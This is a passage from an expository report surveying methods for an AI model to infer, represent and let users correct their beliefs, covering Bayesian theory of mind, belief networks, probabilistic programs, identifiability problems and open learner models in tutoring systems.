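An assistant could make the same mistake as Ana. Suppose it knows about the shared article and gives the supplement a 0.43 chance of working against colds. Ana then says "this supplement works". If the assistant treats this as another independent report with a likelihood ratio of 3, its credence rises to 0.69. But Ana's confidence comes entirely from her friends, whose reports the assistant has already counted. Her statement is strong evidence about what she believes, but it should leave the assistant's credence at 0.43.

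*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist AI, a proposed system that would estimate how probable statements are without pursuing goals of its own. To distinguish a statement from someone's assertion of it, a step called *contextualisation* rewrites most ordinary text before training as a record of who asserted what, with details such as the source and date. "The supplement works" becomes "Ana wrote on 3 March that the supplement works". Only direct measurements, completed computations, proofs and open hypotheses keep the plain factual form.

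One of those open hypotheses is that the supplement works. The system never observes directly whether this is true, but it must consider it as one possible explanation for what Ana wrote. The same hypothesis can help explain statements by many other people, and the stored sources would help the system notice when several of those people are repeating one article. Contextualisation also handles sentences that only look like factual claims. Bengio and colleagues give the example "Red is the best color", which would be recorded as something a particular person said.

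A model of the user also needs to represent what the user believes, separately from what the user wrote and what is true. "Ana wrote that it works" can be true while "Ana believes that it works" is false, because she could have been joking or passing on someone else's opinion. Scientist AI does not separately represent an individual user's credences, because its purpose is to stop an AI from imitating the people it learns from. The proposal lists requirements for contextualisation but leaves the algorithm to later work.

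Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, built and tested a simpler system that labels each claim with its *provenance*, or source. A claim can come from the language model's own parameters, a retrieved document, an inference, or something the user said in the current session. The software assigns the label based on how the claim arrived, so the language model does not have to judge its source. The system always qualifies a claim that it has only from the user with "I believe", however high its confidence, but does not mention that the user was the source.

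The system accepts a user's correction to a stored belief if its confidence in that belief is below 0.75 or if a retrieved document supports the user, and it logs every revision. With a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, it accepted 44% of true corrections to beliefs it held and 15% of false ones. But three of the tests that Cochinescu had specified in advance failed, including the ones for whether the system's hedging matched its accuracy and for what the provenance labels contributed. The benchmark had only 60 facts.

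The design is poorly suited to modelling a user's beliefs because it turns the user's claims into the system's own beliefs about the world. When the system accepts a correction, it stores the claim with a confidence of 0.85, and if it had no earlier belief on the subject, it accepts whatever the user says. The claim keeps its label but is no longer stored as a record of what the user believes. A structured belief model would need to store Ana's 0.69 under her name, where it could not raise the assistant's own credence.

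### A belief network fitted to survey answers

Psychologists use the term *intuitive theory*, or lay theory, for a person's informal and usually incomplete understanding of how something works. The beliefs in such a theory support one another, so an attempt to correct one may fail because of the others. In *Articulating lay theories through graphical models* (2018), Powell, Weisman and Markman give the example of a parent who thinks a baby's immune system is easily overwhelmed. This parent may find it unreasonable to vaccinate a two-month-old against five or more diseases at once. A parent who thinks drug companies corrupt medical research may discount the studies that find vaccines safe.

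To map these connections, Powell and colleagues measured 13 such beliefs and people's intention to vaccinate their children. They asked 1,200 people online to rate several statements about each topic from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". After removing 70 people who failed attention checks, they fit a Bayesian network to data from 80% of the rest and tested it on the other 20%.

An algorithm searched for the arrows that best explained which beliefs went together. The researchers let general beliefs influence more specific ones but not the reverse, so an arrow could run from a preference for natural things to beliefs about additives in vaccines. On a standardised scale, the strengths of the links ranged from about 0.11 to 0.56, ignoring their sign.

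The researchers tested the network by using it to predict each of a new person's 14 scores from the other 13. Predicted and actual scores had an overall correlation of 0.825, and the network accounted for 68% of the variation. Correlations for individual beliefs ranged from 0.30 to 0.90. The researchers had chosen a network with fewer arrows so that people could understand it. More complicated networks fitted the data only slightly better, which is encouraging for a model that users are supposed to read.

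A network like this can help in choosing what to tell people. *Countering Antivaccination Attitudes* (Horne, Powell and colleagues, 2015) reports an earlier experiment in which facts about the dangers of diseases such as measles improved attitudes to vaccination more than the alternative messages did. Reassuring people that vaccines are safe did not work. Powell and colleagues suggest this is because people who distrust medical research may not accept the reassurance, while their beliefs about measles may be easier to change.

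That experiment came before the network, so the network did not guide its choice of message. A later study by Powell, Weisman and Markman (2023) is closer to a real test. *Modeling a network of beliefs surrounding parents' endorsement of COVID vaccines* (Weisman and Gibson, 2025) reports that the 2023 network explained how people revised their beliefs after educational messages and led to a new message that improved attitudes to vaccines.

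Weisman and Gibson applied the same method to COVID vaccines for children. They surveyed 1,524 American parents and fitted a network with 13 nodes and 32 arrows, which accounted for 70% of the variation in scores among parents whose data they had held back for testing. They then simulated changing one belief at a time to predict how much parents' endorsement of the vaccine would change. The most promising targets were beliefs about how well the vaccine protects individuals and communities. For measles, the more effective message had been about the danger of the disease, so the best message seems to depend on the topic. However, the COVID result is only a prediction, because Weisman and Gibson did not test the messages on parents.

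These networks are good evidence that beliefs about a topic are related in predictable ways, but they have two limitations for use in an assistant. First, their credences are agreement ratings, which Weisman and Gibson rescale to run from 0 to 1. "Somewhat agree" becomes about 0.67, although a person who somewhat agrees with a statement may be certain that it is partly true. Second, the arrows are inferred from differences *between* people, so they may not hold for a particular person. Across 1,130 people, distrust of medical research may go with doubts about vaccine safety, but one parent's doubts may come from a bad experience at a clinic, in which case more trust in research would not remove them. Even for the whole sample, the data did not determine the direction of six arrows in the COVID network, so the researchers set those at random.

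### Beliefs as programs

A survey network also contains only the beliefs that researchers thought to include. A parent whose main worry is something else has no node for it. Bayesian cognitive scientists therefore often represent beliefs as probabilistic programs, which can create new variables as they need them. Here is the shared-article version of the supplement example, where `flip(0.2)` comes out true 20% of the time:

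```
works   = flip(0.2)
article = works ? flip(0.6) : flip(0.2)
report1 = article
report2 = article
```

The second line uses the 0.6 chance if the supplement works and the 0.2 chance if it does not. Ana's version would have no article, and each report would have a separate flip.

To draw a conclusion, a computer can run the program many times and keep only the runs that match the evidence, a method called *rejection sampling*. In 1,000 runs, the supplement works in about 200, and the article appears in about 120 of those. The supplement doesn't work in the other 800 or so, and the article appears in about 160 of those. The computer keeps the 280 runs in which the article appears, and the supplement works in 120 of them, or about 43%.

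Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum explain in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought* that probabilistic programs can express everything a Bayesian network can, and more. One of their examples is a function that returns a person's eye colour, usually by calling itself on one of the person's parents and copying the result. A Bayesian network would need a separate node for every ancestor. The function also stores each answer, so it returns the same colour every time it is called on the same person. Goodman and colleagues point out that this theory of eye colour is false but perhaps intuitive. The ability to express such theories is useful in a belief model, which has to describe a user's mistaken theories as precisely as their correct ones.

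They also state a theorem that programs of this kind can represent any probability distribution that a computer can calculate. The format is so flexible that being able to write someone's beliefs as a program is no evidence that they think that way. The evidence has to come from testing whether a particular program predicts what people conclude.

### From sentences to a program

Until recently, scientists had to write these programs by hand. In *rational meaning construction*, one of the methods Tenenbaum surveys, a language model writes part of the code and a separate program does the reasoning. In one test, people read descriptions of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table and judged whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off if someone bumped the table. A language model turned the descriptions into simulations, whose results predicted people's judgements almost as well as an earlier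 model had predicted judgements about pictures.

The language model translated the scene, but people had still written at least part of the underlying world model, such as the rules for how blocks fall. The *model synthesis architecture* has the language model write that part as well. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, tested it on stories about sports tournaments. For a tug-of-war contest, it works like this:

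1. **Translate the story.** The language model turns each result into a line of code that records who beat whom, and each question into a query, such as how hard Val tried in the third match. At this stage "strength" and "effort" are only names.
2. **Fill in background knowledge.** In plain language, the model writes down what the story leaves out. For instance, an athlete's strength stays the same throughout a tournament, while effort varies from match to match.
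3. **List the dependencies.** Strength and effort determine how hard each athlete pulls, the athletes' pulls add up to the team's pull, and the team that pulls harder wins.
4. **Write the program.** One function draws each athlete's strength from a bell curve and stores it. Another draws a new level of effort for every match.
5. **Run it.** Rejection sampling keeps the simulated tournaments that match the reported results, and the answers come from those.

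In the first three steps, the language model writes several drafts and scores them, and the system passes the best ones to the next step. In the fourth, the system keeps the first program that runs.

The finished program can account for surprising results. If Val's teams win every match but one, then in most of the runs that produce those results, Val is strong and did not try hard in the lost match, so the loss lowers the estimate of Val's strength only a little.

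Wong and colleagues ran three experiments with stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In the first, 78 people read stories that explained how strength and other factors affected the results. In the second, 80 people read the same stories with only brief background. In the third, which left out biathlon, 20 people added their own details, such as an athlete having an energy drink or pulling a shoulder muscle, and another 20 judged the extended stories. The system added these details to its program. One version multiplied an athlete's pull by 1.3 after an energy drink and by 0.7 after a shoulder injury.

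In all three experiments, the system's average answers generally matched people's about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half. The system did better overall than the same language model answering directly or after reasoning in words, and the gap was largest for the stories with added details. The methods did about equally well on biathlon. The language model on its own seemed to overreact to surprises, sometimes rating a fast athlete as slower than their rival after a single loss.

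The language model was Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, and far stronger models now exist. Wong and colleagues expected newer reasoning models to do better on their own and to write better programs, so the experiments do not show which approach is best today. The system also had trouble inventing new concepts. It could not properly represent an injury that affected only later matches until the researchers gave it an example of how to handle the order of events.

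The main limitation for an assistant is that these results are averages over many people, while an assistant would have to predict one user, who may have unusual beliefs about how tug-of-war works. As a first step, Wong and colleagues suggest having the system write the program using people's own accounts of what they are thinking about.

### Do people have a belief network at all?

The user may not have a network of credences for the assistant to copy, though all of this seems to assume that they do. Someone may never have thought about how likely a supplement is to work, and may say 0.69 only because somebody asked. On a different day, or with a differently worded question, they might have said 0.5. A detailed graph would then give false precision to credences that did not exist before the conversation.

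The model synthesis architecture suggests a reply, because it does not assume a stored network either. Tenenbaum describes the hypothesis that people build a small model when they need one, using whatever knowledge seems relevant, and can discard it afterwards, rather than carrying around one giant model of everything they know. A credence can therefore be new and still follow predictably from things the person already knew. The experiment with added details gives this some support. Nobody could have had a stored model of that particular tournament with that energy drink, yet a program written for that scenario predicted people's judgements fairly well.

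The reply is only partly convincing. Tenenbaum treats it as an open question whether the brain works like this. People were also less consistent than the theory predicted. Wong and colleagues compared detailed and brief versions of the same stories, and people's answers to the two versions were much less similar than the system's, which barely changed. Some of this variation may be noise, since different people read each version. It may also mean that small changes in a description lead people to build quite different models.

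If people do build their beliefs on demand, an assistant should treat Ana's memories differently from the probabilities she states. Her memory of the two reports, and of what her friends said about the article, may last for months. Her 0.69 is an answer to one question on one day, so the record should include the question and the date. If the assistant asks how likely the supplement is to work, she may build a model that treats her two friends as independent. If it first asks whether they could have read the same thing, she may build a model that includes an article both could have read, and give a lower number, although she has learned nothing new about the supplement.

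## Inferring beliefs from what people say and do

Users rarely state their credences, so an assistant has to infer most of a belief model from indirect evidence, such as purchases, questions and passing remarks. The standard method is *Bayesian theory of mind*, in which an observer looks for the beliefs and goals that would best explain what a person said or did. The observer starts with a model of how people act on their beliefs and goals, then uses Bayes' rule to run it backwards:

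P(beliefs, goals | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, goals) × P(beliefs, goals)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the probability that the person would act this way if they had those beliefs and goals. The second is the prior probability of those beliefs and goals together. Planning leads from beliefs and goals to actions, so researchers call the reverse calculation *inverse planning*.

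Suppose an assistant sees a user buy the supplement, which costs 1.5 units of utility. The assistant considers two possible credences that it works, 0.69 and 0.43, and two possible benefits if it does, 3 and 4.85. It gives each of the four combinations a prior of 25%. It also assumes that people usually choose the better option, but not always:

P(buy) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2V))

Here V is the expected value of buying, which is the credence times the benefit, minus 1.5.

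| Credence | Benefit | V | P(buy) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 26% |
| 0.43 | 3 | −0.2 | 0.39 | 14% |
| 0.69 | 4.85 | 1.9 | 0.98 | 34% |
| 0.43 | 4.85 | 0.6 | 0.76 | 26% |

The purchase raises from 50% to 60% the probability that the user's credence is 0.69. If the assistant had already known that the benefit was 3, the same purchase would have raised that probability to 66%, because a strong dislike of colds could no longer explain the choice.

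### Mazes and food trucks

Early versions of the method inferred only goals. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed people animated figures moving through simple mazes and asked where the figures were going. Their model assumed that each step carried a small penalty and that a figure would usually take an efficient route. It also assumed that the figure could see the whole maze, so the model could not represent a mistaken belief.

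*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) added beliefs to what a model infers from a person's actions. In its scenario, a hungry student leaves his office for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. He sees the Korean truck, walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find that truck behind the building, although it was nowhere in the scene. The model's inferences matched theirs. Walking past the Korean truck makes sense only if he hoped for something better, and he turned back when he found the Lebanese truck, so he wasn't hoping for Lebanese food.

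A later version also infers what the person saw. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, break the calculation into the steps that lead to an action:

P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, desires) × P(new beliefs | percepts, old beliefs) × P(percepts | situation) × prior

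The second term matters here because an assistant may know what a user has read. It can then infer what the user probably believes from that reading, as well as from the user's choices.

In the main experiment, 16 people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 food-truck scenarios. The researchers compared these ratings with the full model and with three simpler ones:

| Model | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
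|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Assumes the student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Ignores the effort of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Uses only cues from the student's movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

On beliefs, the movement cues did about as well as the full model, but the cues' predictions fell mostly into two clusters, and the researchers had to fit the cues' weights to the data from each experiment. The cues also did much worse in a second experiment, in which people worked out where hidden food carts were from how someone searched for them. Overall, the evidence for the method is stronger for desires than for beliefs. Baker and Tenenbaum's group had seen a similar gap in 2011 and suggested that it arises because movements show desires more directly than beliefs. For example, reaching for a glass shows that a person wants it, but shows less directly what they think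 is in it.

These correlations measure how closely the model's guesses match those of human observers. They don't show whether the guesses are correct, because the student was a cartoon and had no beliefs. Testing accuracy requires comparing the model's guesses with the beliefs of a real person.

### Mistaken beliefs in real players

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) came closer to such a test. The researchers had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. Reddy and colleagues assumed that the players' actions made sense given their beliefs about the game's physics, whereas most methods of that time would have treated the errors as random noise. They then looked for the physics that would best explain the actions, and found that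 it described a game that ran more slowly than the real one.

The researchers then used this result to help the players. Whenever a player pressed a key, the software inferred what the player expected to happen and chose the action that would come closest to producing that outcome in the real game. Players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

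The better landings suggest that the inferred beliefs were useful, but they are only indirect evidence that the players held those beliefs. Someone who understood the physics but reacted too slowly might also play as though the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people who know how a system works may still plan with a simplified version of it. The software adapted the controls to the players' beliefs without correcting them, so it used fidelity to improve performance and did not aim for truth-accuracy.

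### Scoring statements about beliefs

Food trucks and thrusters involve beliefs that researchers can list in advance, but people describe beliefs in ordinary sentences. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, used a language model to connect the two. In their puzzles, a player collects keys from closed boxes to unlock doors and reach a gem. An observer sees the player's moves but not what is in the boxes. The system scores a statement about the player's beliefs in four steps:

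1. List every combination of a target gem and contents for the boxes.
2. Weight each combination by how well it explains the player's moves.
3. Have the language model translate a statement such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1" into a logical formula.
4. Add up the weights of the combinations in which the player's belief makes the formula true, and divide by the total weight.

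If the combinations with a red key in box 1 carry 80% of the weight, the statement scores 0.8. The formulas can contain "and", "or" and "not", so the system can also score more complicated statements, such as "the player believes there is a blue or red key in either of two boxes".

The scores correlated at 0.92 with ratings from 100 people when each statement started at even odds, and at 0.86 when every arrangement of keys started out equally likely. For a simpler model, which assumed that the player always moves physically closer to the gem, the correlation was at most 0.19. However, the system assumed that the player knew what was in every box, so the experiment included no false beliefs. Under the same assumption, a user's purchase of the supplement would count as evidence that it works.

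### Language models as part of the calculation

The earlier systems needed a hand-built model of how people plan, which is hard to write for everyday life. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to estimate how likely each action would be if the person had a particular goal and belief. The method then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule, so each action adds evidence about what the person believes and wants.

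Zhang and colleagues tested this on 600 questions about videos of simulated people searching for household objects. The system answered 81.3% correctly and human participants 93.0%. The questions have right answers, so the test measures more than agreement with other observers. The largest language model in the system was Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, so the score reflects an earlier generation of models.

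An assistant can also ask questions, and *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Pep, a system for choosing them. Pep first learns from a set of complete user profiles which preferences tend to go together. With a new user, it keeps a probability distribution over what the user is like, updates it after each answer, and picks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most. After five questions, Pep's responses matched simulated users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning. When two users answered a question differently, Pep changed its follow-up question 39–62% of the time, compared with 0–28% for the other system.

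Pep infers preferences, but one of the researchers' examples depends on a belief. A pregnant woman with a headache may not know that ibuprofen could harm her fetus, in which case she cannot tell the assistant that she needs to avoid it. A profile of her preferences might record that she cares about safety, but not that she is unaware of this risk.

The same way of choosing questions would work for beliefs. Ana, Ben and Caro all give the supplement a credence of 0.69, but for different reasons. Suppose the assistant thinks its user is equally likely to resemble any of them. Asking "How likely is it to work?" would be useless, since all three would give the same answer. Asking how likely it seemed before any friend mentioned it would distinguish Ben, who started at 0.43, from the other two. The answer would provide 0.92 bits of information on average, out of the 1.58 needed to identify which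 of the three the user resembles. Asking how many friends had recommended the supplement would then distinguish Ana from Caro.

### How well language models update during a conversation

Pep keeps its probabilities outside the language model. A simpler design would let the language model itself track the user's beliefs from the conversation, but current evidence suggests that this is risky. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven open-weight language models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, updated their estimates as evidence arrived over several turns.

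In the simplest task, the models received the results of 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time. If every bias is equally likely at first, the ideal estimate of the chance of heads is (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), so three heads in four flips gives 4/6, or about 0.67. Small models' estimates often stayed too close to 0.5. Larger models distinguished better between coins with different biases, but their estimates were often too close to 0 or 1.

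The second task was to work out from 50 film ratings which of four types a user belonged to, and to predict how that user would rate another film. The researchers measured how far each model's probabilities were from the ideal ones, on a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 100. Some gap was inevitable, because the ideal calculation used more detailed information about each type. The largest Llama model was better than the smallest at identifying the user's type, with a distance of 45 compared with 61, but worse at predicting the film rating, with a distance of 53 compared with 28.

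Other tests added a persona that changed how the evidence sounded. For example, a patient who reports the "worst pain ever" may be in serious danger or may habitually exaggerate. In simulated conversations, patients described their symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down or insisted on their own diagnosis. By the middle of the conversation, the best models gave the correct style a probability of about 0.80, but they did not reliably use this to judge how urgent the case was. Several did better when the prompt stated the style they had inferred, so part of the problem was a failure to apply that inference.

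Samanta and colleagues also gave the models social conflicts from Reddit and asked whether the poster was at fault. Models gave a lower probability of fault when they talked to a simulated poster than when they read the same facts without a conversation. The difference was largest early on, and larger models reduced it as more evidence arrived. Whether posters blamed or defended themselves did not significantly affect the final verdict, but it did affect the replies. In 6–20% of turns with self-blaming posters, the models argued against justified blame, compared with at most 5% for the other styles.

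The models in these tests belong to the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families from 2024, and newer ones may update better. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that in strategic games with incomplete information, models' updates were roughly Bayesian at first but got worse as the games went on. In early rounds, beliefs measured inside the models followed Bayes' rule more closely than the beliefs the models stated. Both sets of results favour using a language model to interpret each remark and a separate program to combine the evidence over time.

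### Why choices are not enough

Even a perfect calculation can leave the user's belief undetermined. In the purchase example, the user with a credence of 0.69 and a benefit of 3 values the supplement at about 2.1 units, and so does the user with a credence of 0.43 and a benefit of 4.85. Both would buy it below that price and refuse it above, so observing their choices at different prices would not tell them apart. An assistant that guessed wrong might warn someone about trusting their friends' stories when that person is buying the supplement because they strongly dislike colds.

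This is a problem of *identifiability*, or whether even unlimited data could single out one answer. Baker and colleagues illustrate it with Harold, who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it closed. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book badly enough to check. But if he is holding a book due the next day, he probably came to use the return box. De Font-Reaulx describes a shopper who picks up a can of anchovies, perhaps thinking it is tuna. If an AI already knows that the shopper hates anchovies, a mistake becomes the better explanation. In both cases, the extra information comes from the prior and not from the choice itself.

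A more general difficulty is that a reward may be worth more in some circumstances than in others. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that a person's choices determine their credences only given an assumption about which rewards have the same value in every state of the world. In a simplified version of their example, a dollar will soon be worth either 100 or 200 yen, and a person is indifferent between a ticket that pays a dollar in the first case and one that pays a dollar in the second. If a dollar is equally valuable to them in both cases, their indifference implies a credence of 1/2 in the first case. But the tickets also pay 100 and 200 yen respectively, so if a yen is equally valuable to them in both cases, the same indifference implies a credence of 2/3.

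For a bet on the supplement, the relation is:

odds the user bets at = odds the user believes × (value of money if it works / value of money if it does not)

Suppose a user's credence that a supplement works is 0.43, or odds of 3 to 4, but money would be worth three times as much to them if it worked, because they could spend the money on more supplements. They would then bet at odds of 9 to 4, the same odds as someone with a credence of 0.69 who values money equally either way.

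Both arguments assume that people pursue their goals sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call whatever turns a person's values into actions, including the person's biases, a *planner*, and they list false beliefs among the reasons people act irrationally. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any values, given a suitable planner. A user who buys the supplement every month may want to avoid colds. But the same behaviour fits a user who values the buying itself, one who hates buying it and always does what they like least, and one who has no values and acts purely from habit.

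Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the strange explanations can't be rejected as too complicated, because they are among the simplest if complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. A realistic account has to describe human biases in detail, whereas the strange ones need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the AI knows what the person would do in every situation.

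The proof that any values can fit a person's behaviour is simple and solid. The claim about simplicity is less formal, since it depends on which programming languages count as reasonable. In practice, the result shows only that an AI needs some assumptions about how people think that behaviour alone cannot supply. People seem to share such assumptions already, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

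### Getting better evidence

The most obvious remedy is to ask users for their credences. An honest answer depends on what the user believes, not on how much they dislike colds, so it can distinguish a credence of 0.69 from one of 0.43 when purchases cannot. This assumes that the user has a credence, knows it and is willing to state it. Someone who says "50-50" may mean a probability of one half or just that they have no idea. Someone who expects a lecture may understate their confidence. In the Lunar Lander study, players without assistance rated their intuitive understanding of the game's physics at 4.58 out of 7, slightly above neutral, while playing as though gravity were weaker than it was.

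An assistant should therefore treat a self-report as evidence about a belief, and consider how likely the user would be to make that report under each belief they might hold. Suppose a user says that the supplement "definitely" works, and the assistant thinks that credences of 0.69 and 0.95 are equally likely. Half of all users say "definitely" only at 0.95, and the other half say it at either level. The remark then raises the probability of 0.95 from 1/2 to 2/3. If earlier messages have shown that this user exaggerates, and so would say "definitely" at either level, the probability stays at 1/2. The models in BayesBench often failed to make this kind of adjustment with exaggerating patients.

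Bets give users a reason to be careful. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if the supplement works. If a user would pay at most 69 cents for it, their credence appears to be 0.69. This assumes that the user is neutral about risk, that money is equally valuable to them whether or not the supplement works, and that someone will eventually settle the question. The last condition rules out many beliefs people discuss with an assistant.

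Offering varied choices can also separate users who otherwise look alike. Suppose a shop charges 3 units for the supplement but refunds 2 if it does not work. The offer is worth 2.08 − 3 + 0.31 × 2, or about −0.3, to the user with a credence of 0.69 and a benefit of 3. It is worth 2.08 − 3 + 0.57 × 2, or about 0.2, to the user with a credence of 0.43 and a benefit of 4.85. Only the second user accepts, because they think they will probably get the refund. The method fails if the user's beliefs change between choices, or if the refund is worth more to them in one case than in the other.

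In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) show how observing someone in different situations can reveal a gap in their knowledge. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant but does not realise that she can reach the bakery by walking through an unlocked building. In simulations of this kind, a person went to their preferred goal in the one maze where they could reach it without a shortcut, and settled for the other goal in two more mazes. A model that inferred only values got the preference wrong, because the person had gone to the other goal more often. A model that also accounted for whether the person knew about the shortcuts got the preference right, and its inferences were closer to those of 100 human participants.

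Reddy and colleagues likewise found that one task was not enough to infer a player's beliefs. If a player has only one goal, the data fit a belief that every action leads straight to it. They used tasks with different goals and, in some experiments, assumed that the player's beliefs were fairly close to the real physics. They also had to give the algorithm the player's goals, because inferring goals and beliefs together usually proved too difficult. Lang and Forré's method for interpreting raters instead assumes the raters' beliefs and infers their values.

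Each of these remedies also requires an assumption about how rational the user is. The formula in the purchase example allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. Suppose a user with a credence of 0.69 and a benefit of 3 feels losses two and a half times as strongly as gains. The user weighs the possible gain of 1.5 as 0.69 × 1.5, or about 1.0, and the possible loss of 1.5 as 0.31 × 1.5 × 2.5, or about 1.2, and so does not buy. An observer who knew the benefit but ignored loss aversion would conclude that the user's credence was probably below 0.5.

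The assistant should therefore record the remaining possibilities separately. After seeing only the purchase, it should store a 60% chance that the user's credence is 0.69 and a 40% chance that the credence is 0.43. It should not store the average, 0.59, because it has no reason to think the user holds that credence.

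## Letting the user read and correct the model

An assistant that infers a user's beliefs will get some of them wrong, and the user is usually the person best placed to notice. A belief model is *inspectable* if it passes three tests:

1. The user can see its entries.
2. The user can trace each entry to the evidence for it.
3. When the user changes an entry, the assistant's behaviour changes to match.

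Suppose the assistant has recorded that Ana, from the supplement example, treats her two friends' reports as independent. She opens the record, finds the message it was based on, and writes that she always knew both friends had read the same article. The assistant should then stop explaining that the reports overlap and ask what else makes her hopeful about the supplement.

A display can look right and still have no effect on behaviour. A developer could have a language model write a summary of Ana's beliefs whenever she asks for one. If the assistant's replies depend on the model's internal activity and not on the summary, her correction will change only the summary. This is arguably worse than having no display, because Ana will think she has fixed the mistake. To detect the problem, someone has to change an entry and check whether the assistant's behaviour changes too, because even a summary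 that matches Ana's beliefs may have no effect on the replies.

### Knowledge tracing in tutoring systems

The oldest working examples come from intelligent tutoring systems, which researchers have been developing since the early 1970s. These programs estimate what a student knows and adapt their teaching to it. The survey *Knowledge Tracing* (2022) credits the standard method, *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, to Corbett and Anderson in 1994. For each skill, such as adding fractions, the tutor stores the probability that the student has mastered it. Four parameters control how this probability changes:

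| Parameter | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| Initial mastery | Chance that the student knows the skill before practising | 0.10 |
| Learning | Chance that a student who doesn't know the skill learns it from one problem | 0.25 |
| Slip | Chance of a wrong answer from a student who knows the skill | 0.05 |
| Guess | Chance of a right answer from a student who doesn't | 0.20 |

The values come from *BEAGLE* (2026), a system for simulating students, which takes them from earlier research. Developers can also estimate them from past students' answers, for example with the software library *pyBKT* (2021).

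Suppose a student gets the first problem right. The tutor applies Bayes' rule:

P(knows | right answer) = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.095 / 0.275 ≈ 0.35

It then allows for the chance that the student learned the skill while working on the problem:

0.35 + 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 0.51

If the student gets the next problem wrong, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate from 0.51 to 0.06, and the chance of learning brings it back up to 0.30.

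These estimates come from the list of answers, so anyone who has the list can recompute them. *Learning meets Assessment* (2018) explains that tutoring systems use the estimates to decide when a student should move on to another skill or set of problems.

Knowledge tracing is much simpler than a belief model, though. It estimates whether a student can get the right answer, but not what the student believes when they get it wrong. A student who thinks that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 and a student who has no idea would both get a low score. *Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2025) points out that the standard version also treats skills as independent and assumes that students never forget. *StanBKT* (2026) adds a probability of forgetting. A belief model would also need links between its entries, which the standard version lacks.

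### What happened when students could see the estimates

An *open learner model* shows students the system's estimate of their knowledge. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (Conati, Porayska-Pomsta and Mavrikis, 2018) describes three versions. Students can view a *scrutable* model but not change it. With a *negotiable* model, the student and the system work out the estimate together. Students can change an *editable* model as they like.

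Mabbott and Bull built a negotiable model in which a student who disagreed with an estimate could propose a different one. The system then showed the student its evidence, such as earlier answers that suggested a misconception. A student who still disagreed could try to change the estimate, but had to support the change with evidence by answering a few targeted questions.

Conati and colleagues also report two trials of scrutable models. One tested TARDIS, a program that coaches young people for job interviews and rates behaviour such as eye contact and vocal energy. Of 28 people aged 16 to 18, the half who could see these ratings improved significantly on important interview behaviours. In the other, Long and Aleven gave students a tutor that showed its knowledge-tracing estimates as bars. Students assessed their own skills before they saw the bars, and those who used this system learned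 significantly more.

Both results are encouraging, but they measure learning rather than whether students' corrections made the estimates more accurate. Some of the gain in Long and Aleven's trial may have come from the self-assessment.

More control was not always better. In Mabbott and Bull's study, students liked the editable model least, because they did not trust their own judgement and expected help from the system. Conati and colleagues and *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) both call the evidence on trust anecdotal. A later editable system, which gave students detailed help as they built models of what they knew, significantly improved learning. *TrueLearn* (2023) cites studies in which users found some displays of their knowledge easier to understand than others, so developers should not assume that users can read a belief network.

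A tutoring system can settle most disagreements with a student by asking more questions, because the problems have right answers. A belief model has to handle two kinds of disagreement. If Ana says "I don't believe that", she knows more about what she believes than the assistant does, so the assistant should usually change its record of her belief. If she says "but the supplement does work", the assistant should update only that record, unless she offers new evidence. Users can therefore be allowed to edit the entries about their own beliefs, but they should at most be able to argue for changes to the assistant's own credences.

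Users who doubt their own judgement may accept the record instead of correcting it. If the record shows 0.69, Ana may accept the number because she assumes the assistant worked it out properly. The record would then match her belief only because it had changed her belief. To avoid this, the assistant can follow Long and Aleven's order of steps and ask for the user's own estimate before showing its own.

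### Reading a language model's picture of the user

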